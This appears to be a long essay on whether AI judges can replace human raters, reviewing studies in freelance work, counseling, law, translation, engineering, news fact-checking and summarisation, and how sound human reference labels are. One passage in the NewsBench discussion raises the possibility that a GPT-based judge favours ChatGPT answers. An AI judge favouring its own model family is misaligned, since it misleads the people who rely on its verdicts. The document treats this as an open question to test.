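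The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Three human evaluators judge each result as a reasonable client would, spending 11.4 minutes on average, and the majority decides whether it is good enough. Pairs of evaluators gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is less informative than it seems, because the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of the projects, and people who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. If 5.6% of pairs disagreed, then about 8.4% of the results had a split vote, since one dissenter among three evaluators puts two of the three pairs in disagreement. That is more than three times the share that the best agent passed, so the evaluators may have disagreed about much of the work that came close to succeeding.

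Evaluators also compared pairs of AI results, choosing the first, the second or a tie. They made the same choice 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

The best score has since risen to 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that result from November 2026 alongside 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't say who graded the projects, and refers readers to the model's system card for methods. Who graded them matters much more now than when almost every project failed, because many more results are close enough to acceptable for evaluators to disagree about. The *Remote Labor Index* predicted that agreement would fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

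How evaluators compare work can matter as much as who they are. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rubric score (61.5% and 61.2%), but Opus 5.5's Elo rating was 131 points higher, which means it should win about 68% of direct comparisons. A customer choosing between the two would have to decide whether meeting the listed criteria matters more than being preferred in a direct comparison.

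### Medicine and counseling

In medicine, experts can write the criteria and leave the checking to a model. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1 then checked the answers against the criteria, and OpenAI found that the model's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians' verdicts matched one another. Each verdict covered one narrow point, which is easier to judge than the overall quality of the advice.

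Judge models did much worse when they rated the overall quality of counseling. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counseling experts and four judge models rate 18 Japanese-language conversations between an AI counselor and an AI client with a problem at work. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years of experience, and each conversation received eight to ten expert ratings.

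The three versions of the counselor were GPT-4 Turbo with a short instruction, GPT-4 Turbo with a structured instruction, and Claude 3 Opus with the same structured instruction. With the structured instruction, the models were told to work through a series of steps and respond twice to what the client had said before asking each question. The table shows the average ratings for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5.

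| Counselor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, short instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, structured | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

All four judges scored too high, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average. A developer could still have used them to choose an instruction if each had inflated every score equally, but three of them scored GPT-4 Turbo higher with the short instruction than with the structured one, which the experts clearly preferred. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the difference was almost half a point.

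The judges did better on specific skills. They and the experts also rated four skills from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. On three of these (empathy, partnership with the client and drawing out the client's reasons for change), all four judges agreed with the experts that the structured instruction was better. Claude Opus 4.8's average scores for partnership and drawing out reasons were within a tenth of a point of the experts'.

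The written comments suggest that the overall scores went wrong because judges often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress toward a plan, which poor counseling can easily have too. The experts complained that the counselors gave too much direction and responded only superficially to the client's emotions.

The fourth skill was responding well when a client argues against changing. All four judges scored it about a point or more higher than the experts did, but the experts' ratings were almost useless as a standard because the AI clients rarely argued, which left little to rate.

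A single expert would have been an unreliable standard on the other scales too. Reliability, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.20 to 0.26 for individual experts, and 0.03 for the fourth skill. Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With nine raters, the number a typical conversation received, this gives about 0.69 to 0.76 for the better scales. The experts had no joint training on the scales, while raters in earlier studies of a related scoring system had about 40 hours. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore treat the panel's average as a professional comparison and not as an error-free standard. Still, random disagreement among the experts can't explain why every judge gave every version of the counselor a higher overall score than the panel did.

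### Legal writing

The gap was even larger in the Polish appeal-chamber exam, where three models also took a written test. Each had to decide a dispute over a public contract and write the judgment, which the official examining committee graded. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* then had GPT-4o grade the same three judgments out of 100, with at least 50 points needed to pass.

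| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between them, although the committee found Bielik's far worse than the other two. Among other faults, Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

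The committee and GPT-4o mostly agreed about style. They disagreed most over the use of the law, which was worth 30 points. GPT-4o gave each of the three models 28, while the committee gave them all zero because they had cited provisions that didn't exist, misapplied real ones or merely repeated those in the exam question.

GPT-4o had the official grading criteria and the correct legal analysis when it did this. Having a correct answer had made judges much more accurate on finance questions, where they could often compare a final number with the one in the key. But a legal judgment can cite the same law as the correct analysis and still apply it wrongly. A grader has to follow the argument and know what the law requires to notice the error. Even the committee members thought the judgments looked valid at first, and found the faults only on closer reading.

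Detailed criteria and a correct answer aren't always enough for an AI judge to grade accurately. GPT-4o's grading criteria included whether the models used existing and applicable laws, but it still gave nearly full marks to judgments that didn't. With only three papers and one older judge, this evidence can't show how well current models would grade this exam.

The same researchers found other parts of an appeal much easier to automate. GPT-4.1 answered yes-no questions about formal requirements, such as whether the public body had received notice of the appeal. Its average accuracy was 98.6% on 101 real cases that a researcher had checked by hand. The answers were usually in the documents, so finding them took little legal judgment. The researchers would still have a person review the results.

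### Translation and everyday writing

JUDGE-BENCH, a 2024 study by Bavaresco and colleagues, compared 11 language models with human raters on 20 datasets. The models were reliable on some tasks and poor on others, depending on the property they were rating, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text. Those models are now old, but more recent evidence shows similarly uneven performance.

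Machine translation has used automatic scoring for longer than most fields, but its researchers still treat human evaluation as more reliable. In 2025 the organizers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, published a preliminary ranking from automatic scores. They said that a human evaluation would replace it, and warned that the automatic ranking might favor systems that use similar scorers to choose among their own drafts. Dietz warns of the same problem in search engines.

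*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) compared GPT-5 with human raters on three everyday tasks. Participants worked with a chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and turn sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for C, R, T and W. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people scored 54 results from each task using the same rubric. The human raters were members of the research lab and volunteers, not experts in any of the tasks.

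Morabito and colleagues report that GPT-5 agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.301 and 0.298. But they compared GPT-5 with the average of the three raters, and the raters only with one another individually. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to match. If any two raters have a correlation of *r*, a fourth rater like them should have a correlation with their average of

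*r*√(3 / (1 + 2*r*))

The last column of the table gives this figure, which is the fairer one to compare with GPT-5's.

| Task | Two human raters | GPT-5 and the average of three raters | Expected for a fourth human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Message to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

By this comparison, GPT-5 did somewhat better than another person on the pictures but only about half as well on the message and the jokes. With only 54 results, a correlation below about 0.27 could easily be chance, so the study gives little evidence that GPT-5's scores followed the raters' at all on those two tasks.

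The pictures were the only task with a target that everyone could see. The message was rated on how persuasive and natural it seemed, and the phrases on how funny they were. Morabito and colleagues reasonably point out that people disagree about such things too, so it is unfair to expect high correlations from a judge, but that doesn't justify replacing the raters with it.

### Engineering

The evaluator that matches experts most closely is a program, not a judge model. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could build working simulations in Simulink, software engineers use to design machines and control systems. The 101 tasks cover ten fields, including batteries, robotics and aerospace. For each task, experts wrote tests of how the simulated system should behave in normal operation, under faults and during startup. The evaluator then runs the tests and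 calculates a score.

Two experts rated 30 of the simulations on a five-point scale without seeing the program's scores. The program's scores correlated at 0.94 with the average of the experts' ratings, while the two experts' ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other. Twelve of the simulations had scored zero, and these complete failures probably made the ranking easier. Among the other 18, the correlation was still 0.88.

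This is a success for automatic evaluation, and no expert had to grade the remaining results. But experts had already done much of the work by deciding what each system should do and writing tests for it, and a new task would need its own tests. The evaluator is more like the software tests discussed earlier than a model that reads an answer and gives an opinion.

Zhang and colleagues show that the easier method of comparing each simulation with a correct one built by an engineer would have worked badly. Of 39 simulations that closely resembled the engineer's design, seven scored zero when the program tested them. Simulations with clearly different designs often worked well.

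As in METR's review of software, people also noticed a fault that nobody had written a test for. Experts looked at 31 simulations that scored at least 70 and found that eight had severely disordered layouts. These eight ran well, but another engineer would have had trouble reading them.

### Judges built from experts' standards

Experts can also write a standard for a judge model, use it to label some examples, and then let the judge work alone. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has built judges this way for answers about politics and current events. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, and *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results. Both papers come from Forum AI, which has an interest in the system's success.

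The company first interviews senior journalists, policy experts and former officials about how they would assess particular AI answers. It turns their reasoning into written rules, which other experts try out. Where those experts disagree, the company revises the rules. After one revision, agreement about what type of source an answer had cited rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

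Once the rules are settled, experts label a set of answers, and a senior expert resolves their disagreements. An AI coding agent then suggests changes to the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts match the labels well enough. The last step is to test the judge on new answers that experts have also labeled. The table shows the results.

| What the judge decides | Agreement between experts | Judge's score against the final expert labels |
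|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a government controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a biased answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.75 |

The middle column gives Krippendorff's alpha. The last column gives the F1 score, which is high only if the judge finds most of the cases in a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. The two measures aren't on the same scale, so an F1 score higher than the alpha doesn't mean the judge outperformed the experts.

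The judges did well on sources and neutrality, which are not trivial to assess. Assessing neutrality, for instance, requires working out what kind of question the user asked. If someone requests an argument for one side, the experts' rules count a one-sided answer as neutral and a refusal as a failure.

Checking facts was harder for everyone. Many of the experts' disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, they could reasonably differ over whether "most states" openly criticize the structure of the UN Security Council. The judge's average scores imply that it caught about three quarters of the false claims in the test, but also rejected about a quarter of the true ones. It must reject ordinary true claims much less often, because it marked fewer than 5% of claims in the benchmark itself as false.

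Some of the judge's apparent mistakes were actually the experts' mistakes. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some were still in force. This is good evidence that a judge can help experts find errors, but the review covered only claims the judge rejected, so it can't show how many false claims the judge accepted.

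After this preparation, the judges graded about 12,500 answers from four chatbots. The answers contained roughly 190,000 claims to check, while experts had labeled around 2,500 items in all. No panel of experts could feasibly do that much grading for every new model.

The results are still sensitive to small errors by the judge, because an answer fails the factual test if even one of its claims is judged false. Claude's answers contained 17 claims on average and Gemini's 11.5. If the judge wrongly rejected just 1% of true claims, it would fail about 16% of Claude's entirely correct answers and 11% of Gemini's. A chatbot that makes more claims per answer would therefore look less accurate even if it made no more mistakes.

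An AI judge may also accept mistakes that it would make itself, which could favor chatbots running the same model. The fact-checking judge uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and one of the four chatbots, ChatGPT, was running GPT-5.5. ChatGPT made no false claims in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. ChatGPT may simply have been more accurate, and the judge could look up evidence online. The experts' test included answers from several companies' models, but Wilde and colleagues report only the judge's average performance, which isn't enough to rule out favoritism. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the experts' separately for each chatbot would help to settle the question.

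Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a capable model can't replace what experts contribute. They had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, design their own methods for rating sources without expert labels. The judge built with experts reached a kappa of 0.79 at identifying bad sources, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code's and 0.30 for Codex's.

That gap probably exaggerates how much expert judgment the agents lacked. The experts had defined a bad source partly by category, such as commercial content or state-controlled media, and the agents never saw that definition. They might have done much better with one page of written rules. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to study which parts of the experts' input matter most. One test would be to give an agent the rules without the labels. If it did nearly as well, experts would still have to decide what counts as a bad source, but they could spend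 far less time labeling examples.

Even the judge built with experts was less reliable on whole answers than on individual sources. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. Researchers also have to rebuild the judge for each new field, since rules for news sources don't help with medical advice. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

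A finished judge also needs new expert labels from time to time, because NewsBench replaces about 500 of its prompts every month to keep up with events, and the chatbots change as well.

### What predicts that people are still needed

The studies used different judges and measures, so they can't support a precise rule. But the best predictor of whether a model can replace human raters seems to be whether it can check the work against something definite. GPT-5 could compare a picture with its target, and the Simulink evaluator could run a simulation. A judge has nothing comparable to check against when deciding whether a message is persuasive or whether a counselor has understood a client.

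Breaking a general question into narrower ones often helps, as it did with the counseling conversations. It helps less when the narrower questions still take expert knowledge to answer. A model can check whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, but deciding whether a judgment applies the right law takes almost as much legal knowledge as the examiner has. Although the Polish criteria were specific, applying each one still required that knowledge.

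Human raters are also more necessary when bad work looks good. Clumsy writing in a legal judgment might once have been a sign that its author didn't understand the law. Language models write fluently even when their reasoning is unsound, and AI judges appear to give them too much credit for fluency. Experts can make the same mistake on a first reading, so they need enough time to check the reasoning.

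The need for human raters may grow for a while as candidate models improve. Rejecting a freelance project with missing files takes little expertise, but graders have to make finer distinctions as more of the work becomes good enough to consider. A judge that was adequate for weaker models may therefore not be adequate for stronger ones. GDPval's experts and automated grader both agreed less on the stronger models.

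Disagreement among experts is a less useful guide. When experts often disagree, an AI judge can look as good as a person because neither matches another expert very well, but a company still can't tell whose verdicts are right. Researchers in both the counseling and fact-checking studies needed several experts, or a senior one to settle disputes, before they had a standard worth comparing a judge with.

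The accuracy an AI judge needs depends on what its verdicts are used for. A company choosing between two drafts of a chatbot's instructions can tolerate a judge that is wrong fairly often, as long as it usually picks the better draft. The Polish study points out that law needs decisions that are correct every time, not just on average. No AI judge in these studies comes close to that standard. The human experts don't either, which is one reason courts allow appeals.

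## How sound a reference are human raters?

Most comparisons of AI judges with human raters count the judge as wrong when the two disagree, which is fair only if the raters are right. Critics of human evaluation doubt that they are, because raters often contradict one another and current models can answer questions on many subjects more accurately than most raters can. If human raters are unreliable enough, a judge whose ratings differ from theirs may be the better evaluator.

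### Two panels, one judge

How well an AI judge agrees with people can depend almost entirely on which people researchers ask. SummEval, a widely used benchmark from 2021, contains summaries of 100 news articles by each of 16 systems. Three experts, who had written papers on summarization, and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each group's average. The table shows the range of correlations across the four qualities.

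| | With the experts' ratings | With the crowdworkers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Expert panel | | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One member of the group, compared with the rest | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

A company would find this judge moderately good if it tested it against the experts, but useless if it tested it against the crowdworkers. A stronger model probably wouldn't have agreed with the crowdworkers any better. As Narayanan tested larger models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. Even the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

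The crowdworkers agreed with one another too well to have been clicking at random. SummEval had screened them and paid them an average of $12 an hour. Narayanan found that their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, but not detectably on which system had written it. Perhaps they were responding to how clear or interesting the news story was. The system explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce, so the crowdworkers' ratings couldn't help anyone find out which system wrote the best summaries.

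### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of problem with two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it captures the quality researchers want to measure. Counting the words in an essay gives the same number every time, but it is a poor measure of how good the essay is.

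Averaging scores from more raters makes the result more reliable, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the raters share. In SummEval, the average coherence score had a reliability of 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers, so a researcher who chose between the groups on reliability alone would have picked the crowdworkers.

The standard correction for noisy raters doesn't reveal the problem either. It divides the judge's correlation by the highest value that the raters' noise allows, which is the square root of their reliability. The crowdworkers' ratings contained little noise, so the correction only raises the judge's correlation with their coherence ratings from 0.030 to 0.030/√0.83, or 0.033.

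Narayanan can't say that expertise caused the difference between the groups, because they also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing others' scores. The experts rated twice and could see one another's first scores the second time, so their final ratings are not fully independent. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers.

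The study also covers only one dataset, SummEval, and its judges came from one model family and used one prompt template. Narayanan looked for more datasets among 13 resources that researchers use to validate judges, but only SummEval had separate ratings from two groups, which the analysis needed. Many datasets publish a single combined label, so nobody can check whether another group would have given a different one.

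In an earlier case from machine translation, Markus Freitag and colleagues in 2021 had professional translators mark errors in translations that crowdworkers had already scored for the WMT competition. The two groups ranked the systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics agreed with the translators more closely than the crowdworkers did. This is a good argument for replacing some human raters with software, but it still uses people as the standard, because it depends on trusting the translators more than the crowdworkers.

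Chehbouni and colleagues object more generally that a judge's correlation with human ratings is good evidence only if someone has established that those ratings are valid. They find that studies often define the qualities being rated vaguely or not at all. SummEval told its raters that fluency meant the quality of individual sentences, scored from 1 to 5. Later studies tested judges against those ratings but gave the judges different instructions. One used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and another used no definition and a scale from 1 to 10. Because the instructions differed, it is hard to tell what quality a judge and the original raters are agreeing about.

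### When pooled labels flatter the judge

Raters within one group disagree too. Researchers often combine their ratings into one label, such as the median, and treat it as the right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make an AI judge appear to beat people when it hasn't.

One dataset contains 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. For half of the messages, their ratings spanned at least two points. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.40 among the human raters.

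GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison because its ratings were compared with a median, which is easier to match than one person's rating, as in the study of pictures and funny phrases. He and colleagues made the test fairer by comparing each person with the median of the other five. The human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was too small to be statistically significant. Across all 400 messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75, above the raters' agreement with one another (0.69) but slightly below a person's agreement with the median of the others (0.78).

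Comparing people with an AI judge only on contested items can also favor the judge. In a second dataset, three people rated how fully short summaries described a piece of code. When all three gave different ratings, their agreement with one another was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median rating was 0.41 to 0.45. The human figure had to be low because the researchers had selected these summaries for disagreement among the raters.

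He and colleagues measured this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. They picked the summaries on which two raters disagreed and compared the third rater with those two. This method would have made an ordinary person look superhuman, because the third rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

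Newer models didn't do consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the reasons given in commit messages, below GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models. They were given prompts that earlier researchers had chosen for other models, and GPT-4 was in the study because it had already done best on this dataset.

Two judging systems with more elaborate designs, both built on GPT-5.4-mini, scored higher than a typical person at rating how readable code is (0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40), but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. The nine students who rated that code agreed with one another at only 0.23, so a high score there is weak evidence of who judges readability better.

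### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Even a fair comparison with a median assumes that each item has one right rating. But two careful people can disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, and a single rater may find both answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when evaluators force a rater to choose between answers the rater finds equally reasonable.

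Suppose 10% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 60% think both answers are reasonable. If the undecided raters all answer "not toxic" when they have to choose, 10% of the votes will be for "toxic". If they all answer "toxic", 70% will be. The majority label changes even though nobody's opinion of the comment has. A judge that assesses the comment as the raters do will therefore look right or wrong depending on whether it also settles doubtful cases as they do.

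Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The usual method would have led them to select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for comments with several reasonable ratings. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

This is a better standard, but it requires more from the human raters. Someone also has to decide how to handle doubtful cases. A company that filters toxic comments might remove a comment if half of its raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, or only if nearly all of them do. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision, and improving the judge wouldn't settle it.

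### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison between a judge and individual raters into a pass-or-fail test: a model can replace a person if it represents the rest of the group about as well as that person does. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same ones. The test then has four steps:

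1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how closely that person's label matches the labels of the others, and how closely the model's label matches them.
2. Calculate *m*, the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and *h*, the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count toward both.
3. Subtract an allowance ε from *h*, because people cost more than models. The model wins against this person if *m* is greater than *h* − ε by a statistically significant margin.
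4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose the person is closer to the others on 25 of 100 items, the model is closer on 20, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the model's score *m* is 0.75 and the person's score *h* is 0.80. If the person is an expert, the model needs to beat 0.60 (*h* minus the allowance), and it wins. If the person is a crowdworker, the model needs to beat 0.70, and it doesn't win because a margin of 0.05 on 100 items isn't statistically significant.

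The model can therefore beat an expert who was closer to the group than the model was. This is sensible when deciding how to spend a budget, since the expert's time might be better used elsewhere. But a model that passes the test isn't necessarily as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark that had made judge models popular. Most MT-Bench conversations had only about two raters, which weakens this evidence. The test leaves one rater out, so it usually compared the model and that rater with a single other person's opinion.

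Results also varied within a dataset. In a task describing photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed when asked about color, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A hospital that looked only at the overall result could easily miss this.

A model can also pass the test without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. SummEval's experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. Mistral 7B, a small model whose overall correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.12, passed on consistency for roughly this reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels when the labels are this uneven.

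*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that works when different people have labeled different items, as is common in crowdsourcing. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three labels falls. By default, the model passes if it is statistically clear that the fall is no more than 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.9, it may fall only to 0.89.

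They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations when they reasoned step by step, and in 47% when each used its best prompting method. The higher figure slightly overstates what to expect in practice, because a developer wouldn't know the best method in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

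Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at recognizing the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but it never exceeded 0.61 when a model replaced one of them.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. If agreement is much lower, a model that answers at random can pass, because its answers can hardly reduce agreement any further.

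A model can also pass when it is compared with all the raters but fail when it is compared with one group of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three of the four failed when they used only the Latinx raters' labels.

Both versions of the test need human labels to show that a model can replace human raters. With 100 items and three labels for each, a company would need 300 human labels for every task it wants to hand over to the model. That is little work if the model then labels a million items, but it is hard to justify for an evaluation with only a few hundred.

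### Have judges reached the human ceiling?

Some researchers think that comparing judges with people is no longer useful on subjective tasks. If people barely agree with one another, no judge can agree with them very well, and a good judge may already have reached the limit. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about emotional support chatbots. They say that agreement between human raters levels off at a correlation of about 0.45, so they base trust in their test largely on agreement among judges from five model families. They put that agreement at 0.47 to 0.63 for individual judges and about 0.84 for the whole panel.

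The panel's lead over people comes mostly from averaging. The formula used earlier for the counseling experts gives five people whose ratings correlate at 0.45 a combined reliability of 5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45), or 0.80, nearly as high as the judges' figure. Models also tend to share mistakes, so high agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who judged independently.

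The judges' scores agreed much less with human ratings of real support conversations, with a correlation of about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied scores better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't replace a study in which people apply the same scoring rules.

Their main finding shows why that study would matter. According to the five models that served as judges, GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at withholding advice when it was inappropriate, and an instruction to listen instead of solving the problem restored the ability. They may well be right that GPT-5 gave more advice, but whether that made it worse depends on what people in distress want from a chatbot, which agreement among the models can't establish.

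Agreement among human raters can rise. SummEval's experts agreed much more after seeing one another's scores, and the journalists and policy experts behind NewsBench agreed more after the company clarified its rules. Low agreement sometimes means that a question has no single answer, but it can also mean that nobody explained the question properly. Researchers who assume their first result is the highest agreement possible may give up on human raters too early.

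### Matters of fact and matters of preference

People are a poor reference for factual questions that they often get wrong. Calderon and colleagues cite a study in which language models correctly predicted the results of neuroscience experiments 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for human experts. In another, a model answered 85.0% of the questions on a neurology exam correctly, while people averaged 73.8%.

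Treating the neuroscientists' predictions as correct would have hidden the models' ability. Suppose each experiment had two possible results, and the model and the experts made their mistakes independently. A model that was right 81% of the time would agree with experts who were right 63% of the time on only 0.81 × 0.63 + 0.19 × 0.37 = 58% of questions. A model that copied the experts' answers, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

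The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal model for their test always predicts the majority's answer. If most raters believe a common myth, a model that answers correctly will score worse than they do. Omar and colleagues likewise warn that their test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with people.

Agreement with people is a better guide when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues had one dataset with known answers, a collection of small photographs. The average person identified the object correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

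So AI models can clearly outdo people on matters of fact, but researchers need a better reference than those same people's verdicts to detect this. The neuroscience study used the results of the experiments. People also write exam keys, but they have time to look things up and correct one another. An AI judge can help them do that, as the NewsBench fact-checking judge did.

Without such evidence, the failure of human raters doesn't show that the judge is right. Suppose a panel of economists and a judge model disagree about whether a policy will raise wages in ten years. Even if the economists have a poor record on such questions, the judge would need a good record of its own before anyone had reason to prefer its answer.

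Preferences are different because the evaluation is meant to measure people's own verdicts. If a company wants to know whether its customers find a chatbot funny, a judge that rates the jokes as funny is wrong if the customers don't laugh. If the customers are inconsistent or the company asked too few of them, the remedy is to ask more customers or ask them more carefully.

A model can still predict what most people will prefer better than any one person can. An individual rater has unusual tastes and bad days, while a model that has learned from many people's ratings may come closer to the average. The company could let the model do most of the rating. It would still have to ask customers from time to time, because their tastes may change and only they can show that the model's predictions are wrong. It would also have to decide whose preferences count, since a prediction that suits most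 customers may be wrong for a smaller group.

Many evaluations mix the two kinds of question. People often prefer an answer because they believe it is true, and may change their minds when they learn it isn't. A patient might prefer a confident answer about a drug to a hesitant one, but that preference shouldn't count for much if the confident answer gives the wrong dose.

A hospital could assess accuracy and clarity separately by checking the dose against a reference and asking patients whether the explanation was clear. If it asks patients only to rate overall quality, it can't tell whether a judge disagrees with them because the judge is better at assessing the medicine or worse at assessing what patients understand.
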